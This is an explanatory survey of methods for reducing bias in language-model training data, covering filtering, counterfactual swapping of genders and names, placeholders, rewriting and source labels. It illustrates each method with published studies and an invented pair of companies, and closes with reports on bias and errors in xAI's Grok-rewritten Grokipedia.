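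The C4 word list removed mentions of women almost twice as often as mentions of men from the same background. The losses were also concentrated in certain occupations. Among Western women, the filters for harmful text most often removed mentions of pornographic actors, an occupation that wasn't among the five most common before filtering. A developer may well want to remove that text, but a word list also removes a film actor's biography if it contains a listed word.

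Quality filters deleted far more text, and more of it about men, but they were poor at removing harmful text. The filter based on pages popular on Reddit kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those that other filters had flagged as harmful, so the share of harmful text in the corpus rose by about a quarter.

The later audit by Stranisci and colleagues covers words for groups as well as named people. Among sentences flagged by at least one of four filters, the C4 list flagged 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. Sexual vocabulary therefore accounts for a larger share of the flags on sentences about transgender people, but these percentages don't measure how much of all text about them the list would delete.

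Two linguistics students then read 500 sentences and said whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed, so this figure doesn't estimate the same quantity as the 85% in the base-rate example. The students agreed with each other on 85% of their annotations. Sometimes they saw harm in both removing and keeping a text. They marked some advertisements for sex work for removal because the ads treated women as commodities, and others for keeping because sex workers might otherwise disappear from the data.

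Both studies show that filters remove more text about some groups than others. Neither trained a model on the filtered text, so they don't show how the filtering changes a model's stereotypes about those groups.

### When toxic text helps later training

A filter may also remove examples that a model needs to recognise harmful language. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the one-billion-parameter model OLMo on C4 and posts from 4chan, an internet forum known for offensive content. They kept the amount of C4 text constant and raised the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, training each version twice.

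The pretrained model became more toxic when 10% of its text came from 4chan, scoring 49.5 out of 100 for toxicity on prompts about demographic groups, compared with 41.4 for the model trained only on C4. But it was easier to correct afterwards. Steering, one correction method, finds directions in the model's internal activations that correspond to toxic language and pushes the model away from them as it generates text. When the researchers steered both models to about the same loss of general language ability, the model with 4chan text scored 8.2 and the C4-only model scored 19.8.

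Preference training showed a similar pattern, with scores of 27.5 and 38.9. After training on example responses, the models scored almost the same (37.6 and 39.3). Steering helped most when 4chan text made up about 10% of the training data, and helped less above that.

Li and colleagues think that a model trained on more toxic language represents it more distinctly, so developers can suppress it with less damage to the model's other abilities. As evidence, they report that simple classifiers reading the model's activations identified toxic text slightly more accurately when the model had trained on 4chan. They also cite earlier experiments by Longpre and colleagues, in which filtering out toxic text made models worse at identifying toxicity and at answering most kinds of questions.

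These findings are consistent with the BabyLM experiments. In both, more toxic text made the pretrained model worse, and Trhlik and colleagues did not correct their models afterwards. A developer who plans to release a pretrained model without further training has more reason to filter than one who will detoxify it later. But Li and colleagues measured toxic output and did not test whether stereotypes or reputational priors also become easier to correct when a model has seen more of them.

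### Filtering what the corpus says about a company

Filtering is riskier for a named entity, because negative text about a company often reports something that happened. In the earlier example, 755 sentences about Norvane remained after the developer removed repeated copies of a news report, and 55 of them were negative. Suppose 47 of these report checkable events, such as a fine or a spill, and the other 8 only pass judgment. A filter that deletes negative sentences about Norvane would remove all 55. The model could no longer learn about the court's fine from this text, and it would probably predict a cleaner record than the inspectors found.

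If the filter left Castor's 12 negative sentences in place, it could also reverse the bias and make Castor look like the worse firm. Applying the filter to every company would avoid this, but it would erase accurate priors along with inaccurate ones, so a company with two violations would look the same as a company with twenty.

The 8 sentences that only pass judgment would be a better target, but they make up about 1% of the text about Norvane, so the base-rate problem applies here too. A classifier with the error rates assumed earlier would correctly flag about 7 of them and wrongly flag about 37 of the other 747. Many of the 37 would probably be true reports of fines and spills, because such reports share much of their vocabulary with accusations.

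With one company, though, people can check the results. The 755 sentences came from a sample of one million. A full corpus of a billion sentences with the same proportions would contain about 45,000 flagged sentences about Norvane. One person could read them in roughly three weeks at ten seconds each. Sentences that combine a fact with a judgment would still need rewriting. Removing repeated copies is safer because it leaves at least one copy of every fact.

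None of these studies tested whether filtering reduces entity bias. Yahia et al. and Trhlik et al. measured stereotypes about social groups, and Stranisci and Hardmeier counted mentions of named people without training a model. The closest result comes from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which studied text about AI systems. It reports that filtering brought only marginal gains over adding positive text, and that these gains were too small to justify the effort and the risk of losing useful data.

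## Swapping names and groups to balance the text

Swapping tries to balance the text without the loss of facts that filtering causes.

### How counterfactual data augmentation works

The standard method of this kind is counterfactual data augmentation, which Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, tested on several small models. It works as follows:

1. Compile a list of word pairs, such as he/she, king/queen and actor/actress.
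2. Copy every training sentence that contains a listed word.
3. In the copy, replace each listed word with its partner.
4. Train on the originals and the copies together.

In symbols, the new dataset is

D′ = D ∪ {(c(x), y) : (x, y) ∈ D},

where x is a text, c(x) is the same text after the swap, and y is the correct answer for tasks that have one. The answer y stays the same because it shouldn't depend on gender. A language model simply learns to predict the copies along with the rest of the text.

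Suppose "engineer" appears with "he" in 300 sentences and with "she" in 100. Adding a copy of each sentence with the pronoun swapped brings both totals to 400 and lowers the share of "he" from 75% to 50%. The same process balances every other occupation, so nobody has to work out beforehand which ones the corpus stereotypes.

A plain word swap makes mistakes even in simple sentences. "Her" can correspond to either "him" or "his", and "Queen Elizabeth" would become "King Elizabeth". Lu and colleagues therefore also tried a version that uses grammatical tags to choose the right pronoun and leaves a word unchanged if it refers to someone named in the text.

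They tested both versions on a small language model trained on 36,718 sentences, about a fifth of which contained a gendered word. They compared the log probability of an occupation after "He is a" and after "She is a". In the original model, the two differed by 0.054 on average, so an occupation was typically about 5.5% more likely after one pronoun than after the other. The plain swap reduced the difference to 0.008, and the careful swap reduced it to 0.029. Both models predicted ordinary text almost as well as the original did.

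The careful version probably removed less bias because it left more sentences unswapped. The test also favored the plain version, since Lu and colleagues made the test sentences with the same swap they applied to the training data.

They found larger biases in two models that decide which words in a text refer to the same person. For example, these models linked "doctor" to "he" more readily than to "she". Training on carefully swapped text reduced such gaps by about two-thirds and changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Adding a second correction could overshoot. When the researchers also removed the gender component from one model's word representations after training, an average preference of 2.74 for "he" became a preference of 2.03 for "she".

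### Adding copies or replacing the originals

Adding copies makes the corpus larger and more expensive to train on. A developer can keep its size constant by replacing some original sentences with swapped ones, but the result depends on which sentences change. The table continues the engineer example and adds "nurse", which starts with 20 sentences containing "he" and 180 containing "she".

| Method | Engineer (he / she) | Nurse (he / she) |
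|---|---|---|
| Original text | 300 / 100 | 20 / 180 |
| Add a swapped copy of every sentence | 400 / 400 | 200 / 200 |
| Replace half of all sentences, in both directions | 200 / 200 | 100 / 100 |
| Replace half of the "he" sentences only | 150 / 250 | 10 / 190 |

The last method makes sense if the aim is to mention women more often, because most corpora mention men more. But it overcorrects the stereotype about engineers and strengthens the one about nurses, so a developer who wants to weaken stereotypes has to swap in both directions.

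Replacing sentences with swapped versions also removes true statements. If a biography says that a particular engineer finished her degree in 1974, replacing that sentence leaves only a false version in the corpus. Adding the swapped sentence as a copy keeps the true version as well.

### Swapping in the BabyLM experiments

Trhlik and colleagues tested swapping in pretraining with the same small model and 100-million-word corpus they used to study toxic text. They added a swapped copy of every sentence that contained a gendered word, which made the corpus about 59% larger. The model's bias score rose early and stayed up in ordinary training, but it stopped rising with the swapped copies. The model learned some aspects of language more slowly at first but nearly caught up with longer training. Results were similar across four random seeds, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

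The researchers also trained a control model on a corpus with the same number of extra sentences, but these were random duplicates. Its performance fell as much as that of the model trained with swapped copies, but its bias fell only a little. This suggests that balancing the genders reduced the bias, and that repeating text caused the loss in performance.

The control doesn't rule out the possibility that the results came from a larger share of sentences with gendered words. If the copies added 59%, that share rose from about 59% of the original corpus to about 74% of the new one (118/159). Duplicating random sentences doesn't change the share. Duplicating the gendered sentences without swapping them would have been a better control, because it would have matched the change in topic without changing the ratio of men to women.

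Trhlik and colleagues then tried a more flexible kind of swapping, which Qian and colleagues had introduced in 2022. It replaces the word list with a language model, the "perturber", trained on a large set of human-annotated examples to rewrite references to people's gender, race or age. Unlike a word list, which can only exchange one listed word for another, the perturber can adjust the rest of the sentence to fit. When Qian and colleagues pretrained RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on text rewritten this way, its bias fell substantially and its performance rose slightly.

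The BabyLM version of this experiment needed about 800 times less computing time and gave much the same result. Learned rewriting reduced bias more than word swaps did, and it improved performance. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that the rewritten sentences were more varied and that the perturber may have repaired some badly written ones. But the bias score covers both race and gender, and the perturber changed references to both, while the word swaps changed only gender. Some of the advantage may therefore come from covering more groups rather than from better sentences.

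### A pipeline that checks its swaps

Newer methods use language models to avoid bad swaps. The pipeline in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, developed mainly at the Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems in Germany, has four components:

1. **Word lists.** GPT-4.1 proposes words for each group, and a person removes the unsuitable ones. For gender, 142 pairs remained. The reviewer removed "manager" because it can refer to a woman, and "manageress" because it is archaic.
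2. **Measuring representation.** The pipeline counts the words for each group and calculates how far their shares are from equal.
3. **Removing stereotypes.** A small language model flags possible stereotypes. A larger one then records details of the wording, such as whether the sentence describes a whole group or one person, and a lasting trait or a single action. A formula turns these details into a score from 0 to 1, and the pipeline deletes sentences above a threshold.
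4. **Swapping.** The pipeline replaces words for the larger group with words for smaller ones, in either a plain or a careful version.

The representation score is

DR = ½ Σ |share of group i − 1/M|,

where M is the number of groups. In the researchers' corpus of 50 million tokens from news, Wikipedia and other web pages, 71.6% of the gendered words referred to men and 28.4% to women. DR was therefore ½ × (0.216 + 0.216) = 0.216. The maximum is 0.5 for two groups and 0.8 for five, so scores for gender and religion aren't directly comparable.

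Removing stereotypes from real text proved difficult. The first model's judgements matched human annotators' on 69% of 134 sentences from the corpus, and adding the scoring step raised this to 80%. The pipeline deleted 2.8% of the sentences that mentioned a gender, age group or religion. Its mistakes included "he's a muslim somali immigrant", which describes one man without expressing a stereotype.

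The careful version of swapping skips any sentence that contains a year or a word such as "president", "election" or "war", because a swap there could falsify history. It calculates how many sentences must change to balance the groups, and usually uses a language model to choose the replacement word. A language model then checks whether the new sentence is grammatical and factually sound, and rejects sentences such as "The man is pregnant". One of the researchers judged a sample of 100 sentences, counting a decision as correct if the swap was good or if the pipeline had rightly left the sentence alone.

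| Attribute | Version | Sentences changed | DR before | DR after | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Plain | 190,000 | 0.216 | 0.121 | 40% |
| Gender | Careful | 80,000 | 0.216 | 0.080 | 77% |
| Age | Plain | 18,000 | 0.355 | 0.054 | 23% |
| Age | Careful | 1,300 | 0.355 | 0.334 | 78% |
| Religion | Plain | 6,100 | 0.409 | 0.217 | 6% |
| Religion | Careful | 1,200 | 0.409 | 0.378 | 46% |

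For gender, the careful version was better on both counts. The plain version probably overcorrected. The corpus had 592,243 words for men and 235,461 for women, so changing about 178,000 words from male to female would have balanced the two. The plain version changed at least one word in each of 190,000 sentences, which would leave more words for women than for men. DR does not show this because it measures the size of an imbalance but not its direction.

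For age and religion, a developer has to choose between balance and accuracy. The careful version changed so few sentences that the imbalance hardly changed. The paper's text says that more than 70% of the careful version's decisions were correct, but its results give 46% for religion. The researchers explain that writers constantly mention gender through pronouns, even when it is irrelevant to the subject. Writers seldom mention age or religion unless it matters, and then the rest of the sentence usually depends on it.

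Both versions change sentences in only one direction, as in the last row of the engineer and nurse table. Models fine-tuned on the gender data came to associate women more strongly with jobs such as nursing.

### How swaps go wrong

The paper includes several swaps that should not have happened. The researchers picked these examples from sentences that both versions had changed, so the examples show what kinds of errors occur but not how common they are.

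Some swaps produce odd or ungrammatical text. In the plain version, an athlete's remark about his fans, "especially the kids", became "especially the over-70s", and "our children" in another sentence became "our midlevels". The instructions for the careful version contain similar errors. They give the ungrammatical "Buddhist gathered for worship" as a good replacement for a sentence about Christians, and "The Jewish monk meditated daily" as a natural replacement for one about a Buddhist monk, although mainstream Judaism has no monastic tradition.

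Older word lists have similar faults. Lu and colleagues used a list that pairs "governor" with "matron" and "tutors" with "governesses", so "The governor vetoed the bill" would become "The matron vetoed the bill".

Other swaps produced fluent but false sentences. Lutheran Federal Credit Union became "Jewish federal credit union" in the careful version, and a Catholic school that dismissed a teacher became a Hindu school in a news report. In another report, about a billionaire who wanted to split California into six states, the swap changed the billionaire from a man to a woman. None of these sentences contains a year or one of the listed political words, so the filter did not remove them. The language model that checked them could not look up the events.

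Swapping also can't help groups that are missing from the word lists. The Fraunhofer lists cover men, women and five religions, but not non-binary people or people without a religion. Even listed groups may gain little. The corpus had 377 mentions of Buddhists and 16,725 of Christians. Equal shares for all five religions would require about 5,500 mentions each, and about 93% of the Buddhist ones would be in sentences written about another religion. The training text would then contain the word "Buddhist" more often without much more information about Buddhism.

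In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) tried to make the swapped sentences more natural. After swapping the gendered words, they used Llama 3 8B to rephrase each sentence with more context. They then discarded the 30% of sentences whose meaning was most uncertain to the smaller model they wanted to debias, and fine-tuned that model on the rest.

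For BERT, plain swapping lowered the StereoSet stereotype score from 60.0 to 58.6, where 50 is ideal, but it also lowered the language modelling score from 79.9 to 68.4. With the added context, the stereotype score was 57.8 and the language modelling score 78.7. The results for GPT-2 were similar. The added context therefore prevented most of the drop in language modelling scores, but it reduced bias only slightly more than plain swapping did.

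The study has no control model fine-tuned on text that Llama had rephrased without swapping. Fluent text from a larger model might have been enough to keep the language score from falling. The method would also be risky for text about real companies, because Llama invents the context it adds. For example, it could add a reason for a fine that the court did not give.

### Swapping named entities

Swapping the names of companies or countries is more like swapping religions than swapping genders, because the rest of the sentence usually depends on the name. For example, "TEPCO ran the Fukushima nuclear plant" becomes false if any other company's name replaces TEPCO.

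The sample of text about Norvane and Castor shows what happens if a developer ignores this. Without repeated copies, it contained 755 sentences about Norvane, 55 of them negative, and 200 about Castor, 12 of them negative. Adding a name-swapped copy of each sentence would give both firms 955 sentences, 67 of them negative. But 47 of Norvane's negative sentences reported checkable events, so the corpus would contain 47 false reports about Castor. The swapped copies would also attribute each firm's products, directors and addresses to the other.

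Equal associations are accurate for these two firms because their records are the same. If their records differed, swapping their names would erase accurate priors, as filtering does, and would also add false statements to the training data.

A safer rule is to swap names only where the truth of the sentence doesn't depend on them. In one template from the audit by Elbouanani and colleagues, analysts reacted cautiously to a company's earnings call because they were unsure about its long-term growth. That has probably been true of almost every large listed company at some time, so changing the name does no harm. In a real news item from the same paper, a company's shares gained 0.20% after it beat expectations but cut its outlook for the year. With another name, the item would probably be false, though few readers could tell without a date.

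A developer applying the rule to a whole corpus would need a stricter filter than the Fraunhofer one. The filter would have to skip sentences with dates, sums of money, places, products or other names, which would probably leave few sentences to swap. The careful version changed only 2% of the relevant sentences for age and 6% for religion.

Swapping names in the remaining sentences may also do little to change Norvane's reputation, which comes largely from reports of fines and spills that a developer can't safely swap. Routine sentences about earnings calls probably contribute much less to it. Purely evaluative sentences, such as "Norvane is a disreputable company", contain no facts to falsify, but swapping the names would add an insult to Castor that is no better justified.

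### Invented names and placeholders

A developer can avoid false statements about real firms by using an invented name. A report of a chemical spill could be about "Velmora", as long as the town, the river and the managers also have invented names. The model would still learn how spills and investigations work without connecting this spill to a real company, but it would not learn who caused it. None of the studies discussed here trained a model on text altered in this way.

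Invented names could also create a new bias. Chu and Hou found that models already prefer real brands to invented ones when the products are otherwise identical. If invented names appeared only in reports of scandals, a model might learn to distrust any company it didn't recognise. To prevent this, the developer would have to use invented names in favourable and routine reports too.

Placeholders such as "X" or "the company" let a developer remove a name without inventing anything. For Norvane, the developer could use them only in the 8 sentences that pass judgment without reporting an event, and leave the 47 factual reports unchanged. But if the rest of the article mentions Norvane, a model can easily link "the company" to Norvane. The developer would then have to hide the name throughout the article, including in its facts, or take the simpler option of deleting the 8 sentences.

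In their audit, Elbouanani and colleagues replaced every name with the placeholder "X" and found no significant change in how accurately the models labelled the sentences, though they give no figures. This replacement automatically removes entity bias, because the model receives the same sentence whichever entity it is about, so the test could only show the effect on accuracy. The result is weak evidence that hiding names is harmless, because the researchers had written the sentences so that the name would not matter. The test also involved no training, so a model that has learned a bias against Norvane will show it again when the name reappears.

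### What models lose when names disappear in training

Earlier experiments hid or changed names while training models that classify or search text. Wang and colleagues (2023), whose study includes the example about Bill Gates and Microsoft, compared several methods on two tasks. The models had to identify the relation between two entities in a sentence, such as a person and their city of birth, or answer questions from a passage. Each model was tested on ordinary text and on text with different names, where knowledge about the original entities no longer helps. The table gives the F1 score for relations and the percentage of exactly correct answers for questions.

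| Names in training | Relations, ordinary text | Relations, changed names | Questions, ordinary text | Questions, changed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original names | 71.1 | 62.3 | 79.1 | 63.1 |
| Placeholders | 61.4 | 61.9 | 75.7 | 62.9 |
| Random names of the same type | 66.6 | 65.8 | 76.4 | 70.8 |
| Blends of similar names | 70.8 | 68.0 | 77.0 | 72.2 |

Placeholders worked worst, lowering scores on relations in ordinary text by almost 10 points without helping when the names changed. One reason is that a name also shows what type of thing it refers to. Without it, a model may be unable to tell whether somebody was born in a city or a country. Swapping in random names of the same type preserves some of this information. It improved results on changed names by 3.5 and 7.7 points, but lowered them by 4.5 and 2.7 points on ordinary text, where the real names had been useful.

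Blending did best overall. A model represents each name as a list of numbers, and names with similar uses have similar numbers. For each name, Wang and colleagues found its closest neighbours, such as Steve Jobs and Jeff Bezos for Bill Gates. During training, they replaced the name's numbers with a random mixture of the group's numbers. After training, they always used the group's midpoint. This kept information about roughly what kind of person the sentence described while removing the person's exact identity.

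This changes the model's input layer rather than the training text, so it is not strictly a data intervention. A developer could imitate it in the text by replacing a name with a description, such as "a large electricity company" for TEPCO. The description keeps the type of company but hides which one it is.

Researchers have also tried to subtract the influence of names after training. Wang and colleagues tested a method that compares a model's prediction from the whole sentence with its prediction from the names alone. It preserved accuracy on ordinary text (71.3) but did slightly worse than the unaltered model when the names changed (61.2). Zhu and colleagues applied a similar idea to fake-news detection in 2022. A politician who appears mostly in true stories one year may appear mostly in false ones the next, so a detector that relies on the name soon becomes outdated. Subtracting the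 name's influence helps, but it also discards useful information when an outlet or a person has a long record of publishing false stories.

These experiments tested whether models relied on remembered facts, but didn't measure reputation. Blending might work less well for reputations, because similar entities often share them. If TEPCO's closest neighbours are other power companies with few scandals, blending would still weaken its association with Fukushima. But the audit found that models rated companies from the Global South lower as a group. A Zimbabwean company's closest neighbours may well be other African companies, and blending their names would keep any prejudice the model applies to all of them.

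## Rewriting and labelling text to separate facts from evaluations

Rewriting and labelling keep the company's name in the text but change how the text presents evaluations. Of the five kinds of intervention, this is the closest to what Elbouanani and colleagues recommended.

### One paragraph, three treatments

Suppose an opinion column in an invented newspaper, the *Courier*, contains this paragraph:

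"A court finally caught up with the notorious polluter Norvane in 2021 and fined it €2 million for dumping solvent into a river. The company blames a faulty valve, a feeble excuse from a firm that cares nothing for its neighbours."

| Treatment | Training text |
|---|---|
| Removal | In 2021 a court fined Norvane €2 million for releasing solvent into a river. The company says that a valve failed. |
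| Attribution | In 2021 a court fined Norvane €2 million for releasing solvent into a river. The company says that a valve failed. A *Courier* columnist calls Norvane a "notorious polluter" that "cares nothing for its neighbours", and its explanation "a feeble excuse". |
| Labelling | Source: the *Courier*. Type: opinion column. (The original paragraph follows, unchanged.) |

After removal, a model can still learn about the fine and the company's explanation, but not that a columnist distrusts Norvane. If the court found that Norvane released the solvent deliberately, "dumping" was accurate, and replacing it with "releasing" removes a fact. Somebody who sees only this paragraph can't tell whether it did. Removal also doesn't change the amount of coverage, so 300 articles about Norvane's violations would still outnumber five about Castor's.

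Attribution keeps the opinion in the text as a checkable fact about the columnist. However, the words "notorious polluter" still appear near "Norvane", and pretraining teaches a model to predict them there. The model might learn that one columnist holds this view, or just learn to associate the words with Norvane. Attribution also requires knowing who made the judgment, which is often impossible for anonymous web pages.

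Labelling loses nothing, and some probability shows how it could help. Without labels, the chance that a model expects a word w after the company's name is an average over types of source, s:

P(w | Norvane) = Σ P(s | Norvane) × P(w | Norvane, s).

Suppose opinion columns make up 20% of the text about Norvane and news reports make up the other 80%. A hostile word comes next 10% of the time in columns and 0.5% of the time in reports. A model trained without labels learns to expect a hostile word 2.4% of the time (0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 0.5%). A model trained with labels can learn both rates and use 0.5% when it processes a news report. But if a user asks about Norvane without giving a label, the best prediction is still 2.4%.

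### Finding and correcting evaluative words

Removal and attribution both depend on finding the evaluative words. Wikipedia editors have long done this, because the site's neutrality policy tells them not to state opinions as facts and to prefer nonjudgmental language. In 2020, Pryzant and colleagues searched 423,823 revisions for sentences that editors had changed for this reason, and published the before-and-after pairs as the Wikipedia Neutrality Corpus. On edits that involved a single biased word, their model produced the editor's version 46% of the time. The task is also hard for people, who identified the biased word only 37% of the time in an earlier study by Recasens and colleagues.

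The corpus is an imperfect standard. Roy, Khanna and colleagues (2024) object in *Do the Right Thing, Just Debias!* that many of its pairs only correct grammar or content, and that many "neutral" sentences remain biased. One of their own examples shows how easily a reader can mistake a description for a prejudice. They criticise a similar collection because a corrected sentence about "Nantuko Shade" still calls it a black creature, which they treat as possible racial bias. But Nantuko Shade is a card in the game *Magic: The Gathering*, where black is one of the five colours of magic.

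Roy and colleagues also built a set of 1,507 rewritten sentences, using a scale that gives the highest score to versions that don't mention the group. For example, a sentence about lesbian parents who abused their children becomes one about parents who abused their children. The equivalent for Norvane would be to report the fine without saying who was fined.

Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Like an AI*, tested whether general-purpose models could identify biased sentences from the Wikipedia corpus. They gave 300 sentences, half biased and half corrected, to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral Medium, and tried six prompts with each model. Average accuracy was 58%, against 50% for guessing, and the best combination of model and prompt reached only 63%. Supplying Wikipedia's full policy made no significant difference. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 labelled 83% of the sentences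 biased, while Mistral Medium tended to miss bias. Current models are much newer and may do better.

The models wrongly flagged a sentence reporting that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite. GPT-4 explained that the sentence stated an opinion as a fact, but the sentence only reported what the advertisement said. A rewriting system that made this mistake would delete the columnist's view of Norvane even after somebody had correctly attributed it.

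GPT-4 was better at rewriting sentences already identified as biased. It removed 79% of the words that Wikipedia's editors had removed, but only 37% of the words it removed were ones the editors had also removed. With the simpler of two prompting methods, asking for minimal changes raised the second figure to 47%, with the first at 67%. Editors mostly deleted words, while GPT-4 added more than it removed. In one case an editor deleted only "unfortunately", while GPT-4 also rewrote other parts of the sentence.

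In a blind comparison, 147 people from the general public judged GPT-4's rewrites more neutral than editors' rewrites about 70% of the time. They also thought about 40% of the rewrites, whether by GPT-4 or by editors, had removed information for reasons other than neutrality. Readers' approval is therefore weak evidence that a rewrite has kept the facts.

*UnBias-Plus* (Radwan, ElKady and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent tool that marks each biased phrase, explains the problem and suggests a replacement. The researchers tested two versions of the tool on 350 news samples, half of them biased, and used GPT-4o-mini to judge most of the results.

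| Measure | Smaller model (4 billion parameters) | Larger model (8 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Bias removed | 57.5% | 60.6% |
| Biased words found | 85% | 71% |
| Avoiding needless edits (out of 5) | 3.97 | 4.44 |
| Replacements with invented content | 5.3% | 3.6% |

Even a low rate of invention is a problem in a large training corpus. In the earlier example, a corpus of a billion sentences would contain about 55,000 negative sentences about Norvane. If the larger model replaced one phrase in each, and 3.6% of the replacements contained invented content, about 2,000 sentences would be affected. Radwan and colleagues intend the tool to assist human reviewers, not to replace them.

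### Training on gender-neutral rewriting

In *From Showgirls to Performers*, Bartl and Leavy (2024) tested how language models respond to training text rewritten with gender-neutral terms. They compiled 692 pairs of gendered and neutral terms, such as "fireman" and "fire fighter", and used them to replace the gendered terms in a small collection of news, web pages and Wikipedia articles. In one version, they also replaced "he" and "she" with singular "they". They then fine-tuned three models on about 514,000 tokens.

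The table compares the original models with models trained for three passes on the version with both changes. The ideal CrowS-Pairs score is 50%. RedditBias compares the probabilities a model assigns to stereotypes about different groups, and a negative score indicates bias against women. HONEST measures the share of hurtful completions to sentences about women and men.

| Model | CrowS-Pairs (gender) | RedditBias (gender) | HONEST |
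|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 56.9% → 54.2% | −1.28 → −1.54 | 14.0% → 12.4% |
| PHI-1.5 | 55.7% → 51.9% | −1.83 → −2.71 | 7.9% → 9.3% |
| RoBERTa | 60.2% → 49.0% | −0.50 → +0.22 | 3.5% → 2.8% |

Only RoBERTa improved on all three tests. PHI-1.5, the newest model tested, improved on CrowS-Pairs and got worse on the other two. Some of the changes are small. CrowS-Pairs has 262 pairs of sentences about gender, so GPT-2's improvement amounts to a net change of preference in seven pairs.

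Bartl and Leavy did not fine-tune a control model on the same text without the replacements, so the study can't separate the effect of neutral wording from that of further training on news and encyclopedia articles. They also left the effect on general language ability to future work.

The rewriting also discarded facts. In one sentence, "He told newsmen" became "They told reporters", which no longer shows that the speaker was one man. Replacing "fireman" removes information about gender, which is different from removing a judgment such as "notorious polluter". The study therefore shows that rewritten text can change a model's associations, but it doesn't test whether rewriting can separate facts from reputation. Bias also fell surprisingly little in the experiment where Llama rewrote toxic sentences for a small model, which is a reason for caution.

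### Training with source labels

Labels avoid most of these losses, and they take little work to add because web collections usually record each page's source. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each page's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text. They point out that ordinary training treats a joke about Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, the same way as a biography.

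For the first 90% of pretraining, the model processed each document's label and then learned to predict the document, but not the label. For the last 10%, it trained on documents without labels so that it would also work when users gave none. This last stage was necessary because a model trained only with labels scored 28.8% on a set of difficult science questions when tested without them, compared with 42.7% for an ordinary model.

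A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with both stages on 160 billion tokens matched the average score of an ordinary model trained on 240 billion. Gao and colleagues trained each model only once, but the benefit appeared in several model sizes and three collections of text.

Labels also gave users some control over the trained model. The model answered 60.9% of common-knowledge questions correctly when the prompt began with a trivia site's address, and 53.6% when the prompt began with 4chan's. Starting with Wikipedia's address made its output several times less toxic. Earlier researchers had used short codes, called control tokens, for similar purposes. For example, a developer can mark harmful and acceptable passages with different codes during training, then start every prompt with the "acceptable" code.

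Lower toxicity doesn't mean less reputational bias, and the tests Gao and colleagues report don't show whether a model with source labels would judge Norvane and Castor more equally.

*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trained models on artificial languages, where the researchers knew the hidden category behind each text. Models trained with labels were worse than models trained without them at inferring the category from a short unlabelled prompt, but did as well when the prompt was longer. Many questions about companies are short and unlabelled, so training with labels could make a model worse at telling whether it should respond like a news report or an opinion column.

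*Beyond URLs* (2025) compares other labels, including quality scores and 576 combinations of topic and format, and also tests placing the label after the text. A model trained this way learns to predict the label from the text. Placing "opinion column" at the end might therefore teach a model to recognise opinion without being told. The study is about training efficiency, and this use remains untested.

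Labelling text with the names of news outlets may strengthen a model's preferences among them. Khan and colleagues found that models already favour some outlets by name, and that how often an outlet's name appeared with the phrase "journalistic standards" did not explain the preference. Describing the type of source instead, such as "court record" or "opinion column", reduces this risk. Meaningless codes may also work, since Gao and colleagues found that scrambled web addresses still helped. They concluded that labels work mainly by grouping documents from the same source.

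### When the rewriting model adds its own views

A model that rewrites a corpus can replace one set of judgments with another. On 20 June 2025, Elon Musk announced that xAI would use its model Grok to rewrite text on a very large scale. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge*, Grok would add missing information and delete errors, and xAI would then retrain the model on the result. Musk said that models trained on uncorrected data contained "far too much garbage".

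It is unclear whether the retraining took place. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* reports that xAI had not disclosed the training datasets when it released its next major model. A year later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the company had trained Grok 4.5 alongside the coding tool Cursor, but this doesn't show whether the retraining happened.

In October 2025, xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia with about 885,000 articles, many of them adapted from Wikipedia. According to Musk, as reported in *Elon Musk's 'Grokipedia' cites Wikipedia as a source* (Paoli, 2025), Grok decides what on a page is true, partly true, false or missing, then rewrites the page. This goes well beyond removing evaluative words, because Grok also decides which facts belong in the article.

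Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, found that Grokipedia's articles mostly kept the same people and relationships as Wikipedia's, but the amount of praise and conflict in the language changed on some topics. Grok was more likely to rewrite pages that Wikipedia's editors were arguing about. A rewriting model therefore tends to have the most influence on topics where people find it hardest to agree on neutral wording.

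Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, compared the two encyclopedias' articles about 1,394 members of governments. Four models rated each article on a five-point scale from strongly biased against the politician to strongly biased in favour. On average, they rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles as biased, compared with 30% of Wikipedia's. All four models, including Grok, rated Grokipedia as more biased, though Grok's average scores for the two were close (0.42 and 0.38, where 0 is neutral and 2 is the maximum).

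The direction of the bias also changed. Grokipedia's articles were more favourable to politicians from economically right-wing parties and less favourable to those from parties that support LGBT equality, whom Wikipedia's articles slightly favoured. Vlahos and colleagues did not check the ratings against human judgments. They could not tell whether Grokipedia's bias came from Grok's training or from xAI's instructions, but a model trained on these articles would be exposed to it either way. They add that other language models already cite Grokipedia, so its bias could spread beyond xAI.

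Rewriting can also introduce factual errors about named people. The journalist Bill Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, found 32 errors in Grokipedia's article about him, seven of which were invented details. A second Grokipedia article merged his career with that of a baseball coach of the same name who died in 2002. Adair found no errors in Wikipedia's much shorter article about him, but thought AI could help its editors find missing details and criticism.

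Techdirt's *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia Quietly Stopped Updating In April. Basically No One Noticed* (2026) quotes a Lawfare analysis of 34,519 pages with suggested edits, which found that Grokipedia had also made no decisions on those edits in the previous three months. Updates resumed in late September.

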